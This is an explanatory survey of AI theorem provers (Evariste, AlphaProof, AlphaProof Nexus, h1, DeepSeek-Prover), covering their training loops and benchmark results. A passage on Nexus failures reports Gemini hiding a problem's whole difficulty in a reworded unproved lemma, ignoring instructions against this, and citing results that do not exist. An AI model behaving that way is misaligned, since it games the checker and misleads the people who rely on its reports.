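OpenAI trained its Lean prover in rounds, but Evariste trains continuously. A central controller assigns statements to many copies of the model, which search for proofs and send examples from each finished search to the training machines. Every five minutes, these copies update to the latest model. New examples replace the oldest ones in a fixed-length queue, and training keeps using the original supervised examples throughout. The controller also picks the search settings at random for each attempt, because the best settings vary by theorem.

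To test how often the provers should update, the group used Equations, a small environment it had built in which a prover rewrites equalities and inequalities with 219 elementary rules. Rounding errors in an early version let the model prove anything, and the group fixed them. The model first learned from randomly generated theorems with known proofs, then practised on 160 identities for which it had no proofs, such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh³(x) − 3 cosh(x). Provers that updated every five minutes improved faster and reached a higher final success rate than provers that updated every hour or every six hours. In the main experiment, Evariste proved 91.3% of the identities at some point during training, while the starting model proved at most 36% with a similar number of attempts.

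On Metamath, the experiment compared only updating the model with not updating it. The fixed model levelled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while the model in training passed 74% after seven days. This is cleaner evidence than OpenAI's that training beats trying again, since both systems made the same number of attempts, although one also used computation for training. Only the results on Equations support updating every five minutes rather than at longer intervals. A six-hour update also differs from OpenAI's rounds, which restarted from the base model and kept every proof, so the experiment tests only how often to update.

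### Theorems with and without practice

In the main Metamath run, half the statements the prover practised on came from the training theorems and half from the validation theorems. It never saw the human proofs of the validation theorems, but it had many chances to find its own. Training used none of the test theorems.

| Model | Validation, proved at least once in training | Validation, pass@8 | Validation, pass@32 | Test, pass@8 | Test, pass@32 |
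|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | n/a | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| After online training | 82.6% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

On validation theorems, 32 attempts barely improve on eight, so by the end the model could usually find a proof again quickly if it had ever found one. The 82.6% is the share of theorems on a given list that the system can prove, given days to work on it. For new theorems, the relevant gain is from 61.2% to 72.4% on the test set.

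The supervised model with HTPS already did better than GPT-f, which proved 56.2% of its own test theorems after expert iteration. The search method explains only part of the difference, because HTPS also had a budget of 10,000 expansions per attempt, while GPT-f had 256. The test theorems also differ. Rute (2022), in *Paper*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, pointed out that Meta held out only theorems that no other theorem depends on. These may be easier, since Metamath's users put much of the work into lemmas that the final theorem just combines, or harder, since many are recent. Guillaume Lample replied that a random split had made no difference in early experiments, but that the group hadn't repeated the check at the end.

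### How much the critic adds

To measure the critic's contribution, Lample and colleagues trained a version without one, giving every open goal a value of 0.5. With eight attempts per theorem, the score fell from 68.6% to 64.8% on the Metamath validation set and from 57.4% to 52.2% on the test set. On Equations it fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. (These figures come from smaller training runs than the ones in the table above.) Even without a critic, the search still favored partial proofs with fewer open goals, because it multiplied the goals' values, which gives 0.25 for two open goals and about 0.03 for five.

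The critic's training labels also matter. Evariste's critic is trained to predict 1 for solved goals, 0 for invalid ones, and the average value Q of the best tactic for goals that are still open after many visits. With GPT-f's all-or-nothing labels, the Equations score was 63.1%, worse than with no critic, but the Metamath score barely changed.

The softer labels come partly from the critic's own earlier estimates, so its mistakes can feed back into its training. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* avoids this by recomputing the targets without the network's estimates. A critic may matter less once the policy is strong. When Wang and colleagues turned off value predictions during search, their prover solved 193 of miniF2F's 244 test problems instead of 195, with proofs about one step longer. However, the model had still been trained with those predictions.

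### Which parts of a search to learn from

A finished search contains thousands of goals and tactics, most of which have nothing to do with the final proof. AlphaZero's approach would train on nearly all of them. In that version of Evariste, the policy learns from every goal with enough visits, whether or not the search solved it, and is trained to match the search's distribution over tactics. This distribution corresponds to π in AlphaZero's loss. The alternatives train only on steps from accepted proofs. These can be proofs of the theorem itself or of any goal solved along the way, and the training data can include all such proofs or only the shortest.

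| What the policy learns from | Metamath validation, pass@8 | Metamath test, pass@8 | Equations, proved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's preferences at all goals | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| The shortest proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| The shortest proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

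On the validation theorems, training on the shortest proof of a theorem scores 17 points higher than training on the search's preferences. The supervised model scored 61.0% with the same number of attempts, so training on the preferences seems to have left the prover worse than no online training. One likely reason is that an unprovable goal has no right tactic, unlike a losing chess position, which has a best move. The search still allocates its visits to some tactics for that goal, and the policy learns to copy them.

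The large gains came from training on only the shortest accepted proofs. Training on all accepted proofs of the theorem gave 57.4%, which is also below the supervised model, and on Equations it did no better than the preferences. A checker accepts any valid proof, even one with pointless detours, and the early proofs had many. Evariste's first proof that sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, and the shortest it found later took 69.

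The most useful training signal in these experiments was acceptance by the checker combined with a preference for short proofs. The preference depends on the checker, because comparing lengths makes sense only among proofs known to be correct. Without the checker, the shortest attempt would usually be one that leaves out the hard part.

The 17 points probably overstate the benefit for new theorems. Evariste had attempted the validation theorems during training, and training a model on one short proof of a theorem makes it likely to produce that proof again. On the test theorems, the gap is three points (54.4% to 57.4%). With about 1,000 theorems, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of theorems alone, and Lample and colleagues ran each evaluation only once. Training on the shortest proofs of every solved goal gave the best result on both the test set and Equations.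 I trust the direction of the result, which is the same in all three columns, much more than its size.

The AlphaZero-style version also kept the checker. Solved goals still had a value of 1, the search still dropped invalid ones, and the critic still learned from both. Only the filter on the policy's training data changed. The 51.6% result therefore shows that imitating everything a search does can work poorly even when the search uses a checker. It doesn't show how a system with no checker would do, so it bears only indirectly on iterated amplification.

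Later provers also learn from proofs. *Aristotle* trains its policy on proofs found by search, including proofs of intermediate goals, after filtering out trivial ones. Wang and colleagues train on proofs that Lean has rechecked, and late in training they keep at most two per theorem, chosen for having few steps. Their results also show a weakness of counting steps, which is that a model can shorten a proof by packing several operations into one tactic. Partly for this reason, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2 on problems that the prover could solve both before and after reinforcement learning. The median time to run a tactic rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds.

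Evariste's developers had faced a similar problem in Lean, where they defined the best proof as the one that takes the least computing time. After three days of training, the version using this definition proved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems, compared with 47.5% for the version that minimized proof depth.

### Results in Lean

For the main comparison with GPT-f, Evariste practised on mathlib and on the 327 competition exercises that OpenAI commissioned. In a separate run, it practised on the validation half of miniF2F instead. Scores marked with an asterisk count every problem solved at least once during training, and the others are pass@64.

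| Model | 327 exercises | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test | A100-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 20.8% | 38.5% | 35.3% | 50 |
| GPT-f | 30.6%* | 47.3% | 36.6% | 2,000 |
| Evariste, 1 day on the exercises | 33.6%* | 46.7% | 38.9% | 230 |
| Evariste, 7 days on the exercises | 42.5%* | 47.5% | 40.6% | 1,620 |
| Evariste, practising on miniF2F validation | 32.1% | 58.6%* | 41.0% | 1,360 |

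Rute couldn't find the 30.6% figure in OpenAI's paper, but it matches the 100 out of 327 exercises that OpenAI reported solving over the whole process. Evariste solved 139, but it made about 250 attempts at each exercise in the first day alone, compared with 64 searches in GPT-f's eight rounds. On the test problems, which neither system had trained on, Evariste led by four points, or about ten problems, after seven days. The one-day run is more impressive, since it beat GPT-f on the test set with roughly a tenth of the GPU time.

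Practising on the validation problems raised the score on those problems to 58.6% but left the test score almost unchanged, at 41.0%. With Metamath, too, the system improved much more on the problems it worked on than on others. Rute saw a practical use for this, since someone who has broken a large formalization into lemmas could leave a prover working on the whole list for days.

Meta AI announced that the prover had solved ten International Mathematical Olympiad problems, five times as many as any earlier system. One of the olympiad proofs printed in the paper, for a problem from 2001, fails once an error in the problem's Lean statement is corrected. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, which made the problem easier than the original.

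Timothée Lacroix, one of the developers, said in the chat thread that a large gap remained between these results and truly insightful olympiad proofs. He added that the group had believed strongly in OpenAI's hand-made curriculum, but that a supply of statements alone didn't seem to be enough. In their paper, Lample and colleagues conclude that proof search on existing collections of theorems will probably not produce enough training data in the long run, and they expect provers to need a way to generate new theorems automatically.

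## AlphaProof: from olympiad problems to open conjectures

Mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language than anyone has formalized. To get around the shortage of practice statements that Meta's researchers had foreseen, DeepMind trained one language model to translate these problems into Lean and another, AlphaProof, to prove the translations. AlphaProof produced three of the four olympiad solutions that Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method in *Nature* more than a year later.

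In 2026 DeepMind combined AlphaProof with a general language model, and the pair solved nine open problems from a well-known collection. The general model then solved the same nine without AlphaProof, so it is no longer obvious that a specialized prover is worth training.

### One million problems, eighty million statements

DeepMind built its autoformalizer, the model that translates problems into Lean, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's general language models. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, from pre-algebra to olympiad level, and wrote out the reasoning behind the translation for about 50 of them. Gemini imitated those 50 to produce reasoning for the others. This gave roughly 7,000 training examples, each with a problem, the reasoning and a Lean statement.

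To get more examples, the researchers had the model translate problems for which they already had a trusted Lean version. Two correct translations rarely match word for word, so AlphaProof, running with limited compute, tried to prove that the new statement was equivalent to the trusted one. The successes were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples, making this a form of expert iteration applied to translation. However, the test can accept wrong translations, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. If AlphaProof can prove both outright, it can prove them equivalent even when they are about different things. Limiting the compute makes this unlikely for hard problems but not for easy ones.

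Before the 2024 olympiad, Lean experts checked the model's translations of 50 past olympiad problems and judged 60% of them correct. The rate was 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics.

DeepMind ran the autoformalizer on about one million problems, kept several versions of each, and repeated the process as the model improved. This produced about 80 million Lean statements. OpenAI's hand-made set, a version of which DeepMind also used, had 327. Some problems ask for an answer, as in "find all n such that…", but a Lean statement has to contain the answer before anyone can prove it, so the researchers collected plausible answers and inserted them. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips), more than the roughly 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main training run on the statements.

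### Why a mistranslated statement is still useful

Even if easy problems translate more reliably than olympiad ones, millions of the 80 million statements must differ in meaning from the original problems. AlphaProof can still learn from these statements because they come without solutions. Lean checks a proof against the statement as written, so an accepted proof is correct for that statement, and its steps are good examples of how to prove things. In most kinds of training, such errors would do damage, because the model would be trained on a question paired with the answer to a different question and learn something false.

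Many mistranslations are false, and AlphaProof can learn from those as well. For example, a translation of "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" might leave out "greater than 2". A system that only looks for proofs would fail on this statement, because 2 is a counterexample. AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement by searching for a proof of its exact negation, which Lean checks as strictly as any other proof. Half of the attempts in the main training run were attempts at disproof, according to the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement.

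A bad translation can still waste effort. If its assumptions contradict each other, it can be proved just by deriving the contradiction, as with OpenAI's exercise about f and g. If it is much harder than the original, AlphaProof may never prove or disprove it. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof often settled incorrect versions quickly during training, and that some were interesting problems in their own right. Having many versions of each problem also makes it more likely that at least one is right.

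So accuracy matters less for training statements than one would expect, though it is still essential for test statements. But the system would presumably learn little about olympiad problems from a training set too far from real mathematics.

### Counting the steps that remain

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. One part reads the current goals and assumptions, a second generates tactics six at a time, and a third estimates how many steps the proof still needs. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the value of a goal is minus the number of steps left.

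HyperTree Proof Search multiplied the values of a tactic's subgoals. AlphaProof takes the minimum, which corresponds to the longest branch:

V(s) = min V(s′), with s′ running over the subgoals of s.

Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need five steps each, and another leaves two that need one step and nine. Both leave ten steps in total, but their values are −5 and −9, so the search ranks the even split higher. Hubert and colleagues considered adding up the steps, which would favour the shortest proof overall, but chose the minimum of the subgoals' values because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

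The search uses nearly the same selection rule as HyperTree Proof Search. For the average value Q of a tactic, it uses

Q = γ^(−V−1), with γ = 0.99.

A tactic that finishes the goal has V = −1 and gets a score of 1. A tactic on an 11-step path gets about 0.90, and one on a 51-step path gets about 0.61. When a goal has split into several subgoals, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, so it goes to the unproved subgoal that looks hardest.

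Six tactics may all be wrong, so the search samples more at goals it keeps returning to. It adds another six whenever

n ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6,

where n is the number of batches sampled so far and N the number of visits. By this formula, a goal gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits. The search also never commits to a step. A chess program has to make a move and then start looking again from the new position, but AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it.

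The ordinary Lean program checks each finished proof again. A separate check confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out proofs that rely on `sorry`.

Rewarding short proofs has a side effect that Wang and colleagues also saw in their prover, which is that long, dense tactics become attractive. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad asks for a proof that if a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, then

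(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1.

Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's proof, which has two steps. The first uses a standard inequality between weighted averages to show that aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, which GPT-f had also relied on, with the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. Other proofs in the supplement are much longer and close to unreadable.

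### Practising at the edge of its ability

Before the main loop, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 human proof steps from mathlib. The second stage took only about 10 TPU-days.

In the main loop, a program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker hands out statements to many copies of the prover. It gives priority, with a weight of 1, to statements that the prover has hardly tried and to those it has solved in some recent attempts but not in others. The weight drops to 0.1 for a statement that stays unsolved after repeated attempts and to 0.001 for one that the prover can reliably prove. The matchmaker doesn't hand out disproved statements again. Each search starts with a budget of 250 simulations, where a simulation is one pass down the search tree and back. The budget grows by 17% with each recent failure on that statement,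 up to 16,000.

OpenAI had relied on people to supply problems of suitable difficulty. AlphaProof's matchmaker can find them by trial and error among 80 million statements, and the statements it selects change as the prover improves.

The network trains on steps from accepted proofs and disproofs, mixed with 10% human steps from mathlib. The policy learns from the tactics in those proofs rather than from the search's weighting of tactics, an approach Meta's researchers had found to work best. The value estimate is trained on the number of steps each solved goal took and, unlike GPT-f's value function, never on goals that a search left open.

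During training, the prover settled more and more of the 80 million statements, until only a fraction remained undecided. Its scores on problems outside the training set also rose. By the end, it could solve about 30% of a set of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. OpenAI's best evidence that training does more than reduce the number of attempts needed had come from artificial inequalities. AlphaProof's results provide the same kind of evidence from real competition problems, which people formalized and the prover had never practised on.

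### Training on one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can keep training on the problem it failed to solve. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the training takes place after the system has received the test problem. For a target statement T it works as follows:

1. **Variants.** Gemini writes variants of T, guided by 791 examples of how one might vary a problem. A variant can be a special case, a generalization, a lemma that might help, an analogous problem or a step in a possible proof. A separate program makes systematic small changes to the assumptions and the conclusion.
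2. **Expansion.** Lean discards variants that aren't well-formed. Promising ones, such as those whose text is close to T, become the starting points for further variants, in up to 15 rounds. The process yields hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.
3. **Practice.** A copy of the trained prover runs the main loop on the variants and on T itself, and trains on every proof and disproof it finds.
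4. **Stopping.** Once the prover has proved T, work on T and its variants ends.

For a problem about all functions with a certain property, a variant might assume that the function is a straight line, or ask only for its value at 0. Nobody has to check that a variant is true or helpful, for the same reason that nobody has to check the translations.

Polu and colleagues had worried about the lack of easier practice problems. DeepMind addresses this by having a language model generate a huge number of candidate problems and having the prover try them to see which it can solve.

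The table gives the results on three sets of problems. The olympiad set has 258 past non-geometry problems that DeepMind's experts formalized. The Putnam set has 189 problems from an American competition for undergraduates. The miniF2F set is the test half of that benchmark, in which DeepMind had corrected errors in the problem statements.

| Method and average compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam | miniF2F |
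|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | 96.3% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% | 97.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% | 99.6% |

Evariste solved 41% of miniF2F's uncorrected test problems in 2022, but by the time of AlphaProof that benchmark had little room left to show improvement. On the two harder sets, test-time training raised the share of problems solved by about 15 and 17 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search.

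Test-time training also used 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-TPU-hour search. Increasing search from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the olympiad set. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about four points with search and about five with test-time training. The published results include no search that used 500 TPU-days, so they don't show how much of the gain from test-time training comes from training on variants and how much from the extra compute. The training plausibly matters, because search usually has diminishing returns as it grows.

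The gains differ a lot by subject. With the largest budget, the prover solved 76% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Part of the reason may be that combinatorics was also the autoformalizer's worst subject, so AlphaProof probably had fewer faithfully formalized combinatorics problems to train on.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems came out. The competition has six problems, worth seven points each.

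| Problem | Subject | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof |

Human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean as soon as they were public. Problem 5 was so awkward to formalize that the first day's attempts failed. Mathlib lacked many of the notions used in olympiad geometry, so problem 4 went to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. DeepMind had consulted the judges about the human translations, and the judges were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, the autoformalizer correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof could therefore have started from machine translations of these problems if someone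 had checked that they were correct.

Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidate answers, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

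Each of AlphaProof's three solutions then took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than human contestants get. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers judged the proofs by the official rules and gave every solved problem full marks. The total was 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Only five human contestants solved problem 6.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

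Hubert and colleagues say AlphaProof succeeded within a fixed library of mathematical concepts, and they expected research mathematics to be harder because it involves building new theory. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepMind's next project, AlphaProof Nexus, which left more of the planning to a general model.

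A mathematician gives the system a Lean file that states a theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch in which some lemmas are still marked `sorry`, and it can send those lemmas to AlphaProof. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Gemini then revises the sketch.

One example is Erdős problem 125. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, and let B be the same in base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed share of the numbers from 1 to N, however large N gets. The problem had been open since 1996.

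Gemini guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the one that contained the main difficulty. Gemini then split that lemma into smaller claims, including that some power of 3 lies very close to some power of 4 and that the set of sums has gaps at such places. After several more revisions, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

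The full system also keeps a database of sketches. Lean can check whether a proof is complete, but it can't compare how promising two unfinished sketches are. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks sketches by how plausible, clear and original they are. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and mostly develops the highest-rated sketches. The ratings only guide the search, and a proof must still pass Lean's check to count.

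DeepMind ran the full system on 353 formalized problems from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The nine include two parts of problem 12, two parts of problem 741, and variants of problems 26 and 138 rather than the main questions. Erdős didn't pose the variant of problem 26. For each solution, experts confirmed that the Lean statement matched the conjecture.

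Gemini also translated 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the correct first few terms. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers judged to be correctly formalized and previously unproven.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the money spent on the 344 problems the system didn't solve, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable ones was expensive.

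The failures show how much the system needed Lean, since a hurried reader might have accepted some of the flawed arguments. Gemini often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that was just the theorem slightly reworded, and explicit instructions not to do this had no effect. In other sketches, it left lemmas unproved and cited them as known results from the literature, but when the researchers looked them up, the results didn't exist.

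### The same nine problems without AlphaProof

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested which parts of the system were necessary. Their simplest version, the basic agent, has no AlphaProof and no database. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the Lean file, Lean compiles it and returns any errors, and Gemini tries again. At the end of each long session, Gemini writes a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

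With 100 attempts per problem, the basic agent solved all nine. It was expensive on the hardest problems, and the full system cut the cost by a factor of two to five on problems 125 and 138. On the other problems in the main comparison, the full system cost about twice as much as the basic agent. Giving the basic agent access to AlphaProof made little difference on four of the six problems in that comparison, but lowered the cost on problem 125 and the second part of problem 12. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

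This surprised the researchers, because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute the improvement to better language models as well as to Lean's feedback.

The comparison has limits for both systems. The nine problems were on the list because the full system had solved them, and the researchers report no run of the basic agent on the other 344, so it isn't known how many problems it would have solved by itself. AlphaProof ran with a small budget, typically 400 simulations per goal, and without the test-time training that had produced its olympiad solutions. At the rate Tsoukalas and colleagues give, about $60 for 27.5 TPU-hours, test-time training at the largest benchmark setting of 500 TPU-days would cost about $26,000 per problem.

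### What is left for a specialized prover

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper dated 30 October, tried the simple approach with a wider range of models. Its program, also called h1, lets a general model edit a Lean file, see the errors after each edit and search mathlib. When the model submits a proof, a separate validator checks it against the original statement. If the validator rejects it, a language model summarizes the progress and the work continues until the money runs out. The program includes no instructions on how to plan a proof or when to split a goal.

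One of their tests uses 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model with public weights, matched that in h1 with a limit of under $0.30 per problem, and solved 64 at $4.89. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, while Leanstral 1.5, a model trained specifically for Lean, solved 34.

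General models may have been trained on solutions to such problems, and Moalla and colleagues say they can't measure how much this helped. That objection doesn't apply to new problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates the 2026 olympiad, solved all six of that year's problems in h1 for about $8 each, again from statements that others had formalized. It also settled eight of the 236 open problems the researchers gave it.

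Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems, using the same Gemini model. On five of them, a single long attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full Nexus system. On the sixth, problem 125, all 16 of h1's attempts ended with Lean timing out. Nexus solved it, but so did the basic agent, so even this problem doesn't require AlphaProof.

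On this evidence, a separately trained prover like AlphaProof offers little beyond lower costs on a few hard problems, and cheap general models are narrowing that advantage. Expert iteration may still matter, because general models are also trained with reinforcement learning, and Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that more of it improves reasoning. The developers of general models may well train them on Lean proofs in much the way DeepMind trained AlphaProof. Moalla and colleagues call most frontier models black boxes, and outsiders can't tell how much of their skill in Lean comes from such training. The results are therefore stronger evidence against keeping the prover separate than against training on checked proofs.

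For the same reason, AlphaProof is still the better source of evidence about the training loop. DeepMind has published what the network practised on, what it was rewarded for, and how its scores changed during training. In h1, Lean only reports errors and rejects bad proofs, and has no influence on the model's weights.

Those two functions still make a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the algebra problems in Claude Code, a general coding program, and 73 when the researchers added h1's instructions and Lean tools. Even then, it could stop without having its proof validated or give up after a rejection. The same model solved 83 in h1, where a rejection always leads to another round.

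## DeepSeek-Prover: whole proofs and planned subgoals

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published three Lean provers between May 2024 and April 2025 and released the models for others to use. The first translates competition problems into Lean and trains on the proofs it finds, as AlphaProof does. It appeared two months before DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad result. DeepSeek's models write a complete proof in one go, whereas GPT-f, Evariste and AlphaProof propose one tactic at a time. For the third version, a large general model also wrote proof outlines with gaps, and a smaller model filled in the gaps.

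Since the models are public, other groups have built on them and tried similar methods. Their results cast some doubt on DeepSeek's findings that reinforcement learning makes a prover more capable and that outlines help it.

### Filtering machine-made statements

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, collected 869,659 problems from the web, mostly high-school and undergraduate algebra and number theory. To teach a 7-billion-parameter model to translate these into Lean, they used a dataset in which GPT-4 had described Lean statements from mathlib in ordinary English. The Lean half of each example was therefore sound, even if the English was clumsy.

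The resulting translations were often poor, so the researchers filtered them twice. In the first filter, the model graded each statement from "excellent" to "poor", and the researchers discarded those with the two lowest grades. Some of the criteria, such as relevance to current research and interdisciplinary potential, are strange for school exercises, but the grades still helped identify better training data. A model trained on proofs of the higher-graded statements solved 42.6% of miniF2F's test problems in 128 attempts, compared with 38.1% for a model trained on an equal amount of data from the lower-graded ones.

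The second filter looks for contradictory assumptions. One translation assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. Setting z to 1 gives 1 = −1, from which anything follows, including the intended conclusion about an angle. To catch such cases, the researchers replace the conclusion with `False`, which can be proved only if the assumptions contradict each other. If the prover finds a proof, they drop the statement. This test could have caught OpenAI's faulty exercise about f and g. A statement can pass and still have contradictory assumptions, because the prover may fail to find the contradiction.

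Another example from the paper shows how hard it is to get a statement right even by hand. The problem is to prove that D² = 154, where D is the determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2). The translation includes the hypothesis that the determinant equals the same D for all non-zero a, b and c. This is contradictory, because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 for (1, 1, 1) and 2 for (1, 1, 2), so the filter rightly rejects the statement. Xin and colleagues then propose a corrected version, in which D depends on a, b and c. That removes the contradiction, but the new statement is false, since D² is 169 when all three numbers are 1. The original problem had probably lost a condition.

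### Trying to prove the opposite

The two filters left 712,073 statements, of which at least a fifth were still incorrect. To avoid using the full number of attempts on statements with no proof, the researchers ran two searches side by side for each statement. One search tried to prove the conclusion P from the assumptions Γ, and the other tried to prove "not P" from Γ. Both stopped as soon as either succeeded, and the successful proof went into the training data.

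The filter for contradictions is still necessary. Contradictory assumptions prove both P and "not P", so without the filter the outcome would depend only on which search finished first.

DeepSeek's version of the negation, taken literally, is also a weaker test for false statements than AlphaProof's. For example, it is false that every prime number is odd. The exact negation is that some prime is not odd, which is true because 2 is prime. DeepSeek's version keeps the assumption that n is prime and negates only the conclusion, which gives the statement that no prime is odd. That is also false, so the searches for a proof of the original statement and of its negation both use their whole budget without success. The method works best on statements that fail in every case, such as a problem with the wrong numerical answer.

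### Rounds of retraining

After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new proofs and used the improved model to translate, filter and prove again. They stopped when the gains became marginal. These are the scores on miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem:

| Round | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 45.1% |
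| 4 | 59.4% | 46.3% |

After the last round, the model solved only about three more test problems, although the validation score was still rising steadily. By the end, the process had produced eight million statements with proofs.

The amount of training data seems to matter less than the total of eight million proofs would suggest. In a separate experiment, the test score rose from 24.2% with 1,000 training proofs to 37.7% with 100,000, but only to 40.2% with all eight million. In another comparison by Xin and colleagues, training on proofs from mathlib gave a score of 31.2%, while training on the translated problems gave 42.6%. The mathlib set contained only a thirteenth as much text, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the kind of problem.

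Writing whole proofs was efficient. The final model scored 46.3% with 64 attempts, each a single piece of text that Lean checks once, while Evariste had reached 41.0% with 64 searches of up to 5,000 model calls each. Increasing the number of attempts to 65,536 per problem raised the score only to 50.0%.

### Restarting from the first error

A model that writes a whole proof never sees the goals its tactics produce. It has to guess them, and if it guesses wrong at the third step, everything after that is aimed at the wrong goal. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, added a way to recover. Suppose the model attempts the Lean tutorial's theorem, p ∧ (q ∧ p), and uses the wrong assumption in the second line:

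```
apply And.intro
exact hq
exact And.intro hq hp
```

Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second. The system keeps the first line, deletes the rest, and adds a comment that lists the open goals, p and q ∧ p. The model then writes a new ending without seeing the line that failed or Lean's error message.

To prepare the model for such comments, the researchers inserted Lean's goals into the proofs in its training data and trained it to predict them along with the tactics. The model therefore learned from an accepted proof what each step does as well as how to write the whole proof. The researchers also had a larger DeepSeek model add plain-language explanations, because the first prover had tended to apply powerful tactics without any visible plan.

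### Lean's verdict as the reward

The first DeepSeek-Prover learned only from accepted proofs. Version 1.5 adds reinforcement learning, which also uses rejected proofs. The model writes 32 proofs of a theorem, and each gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each proof's reward with the group's average. If Lean accepts eight of the 32, the average is 0.25, so the accepted proofs are 0.75 above it and the rejected ones are 0.25 below. Training then makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

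Training needs no critic, because the group average replaces it. A group gives no training signal if its proofs all succeed or all fail, so the researchers used only theorems that the model could prove some of the time, about 4,500 in all.

Failed proofs are also more reliable negative examples here than the unproved goals used to train GPT-f's value function, some of which were provable. The label "failed" applies only to the proof that Lean rejected, so it is correct even if the theorem has another proof. The exception is the occasional valid proof that is rejected because it runs out of time.

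Reinforcement learning raised the miniF2F test score slightly, from 50.4% to 51.6% with 128 attempts and from 57.4% to 60.2% with 102,400. Xin and colleagues argue that this is a real increase in ability, because the advantage should have shrunk with more attempts if training had only made the model quicker to find proofs it could already find.

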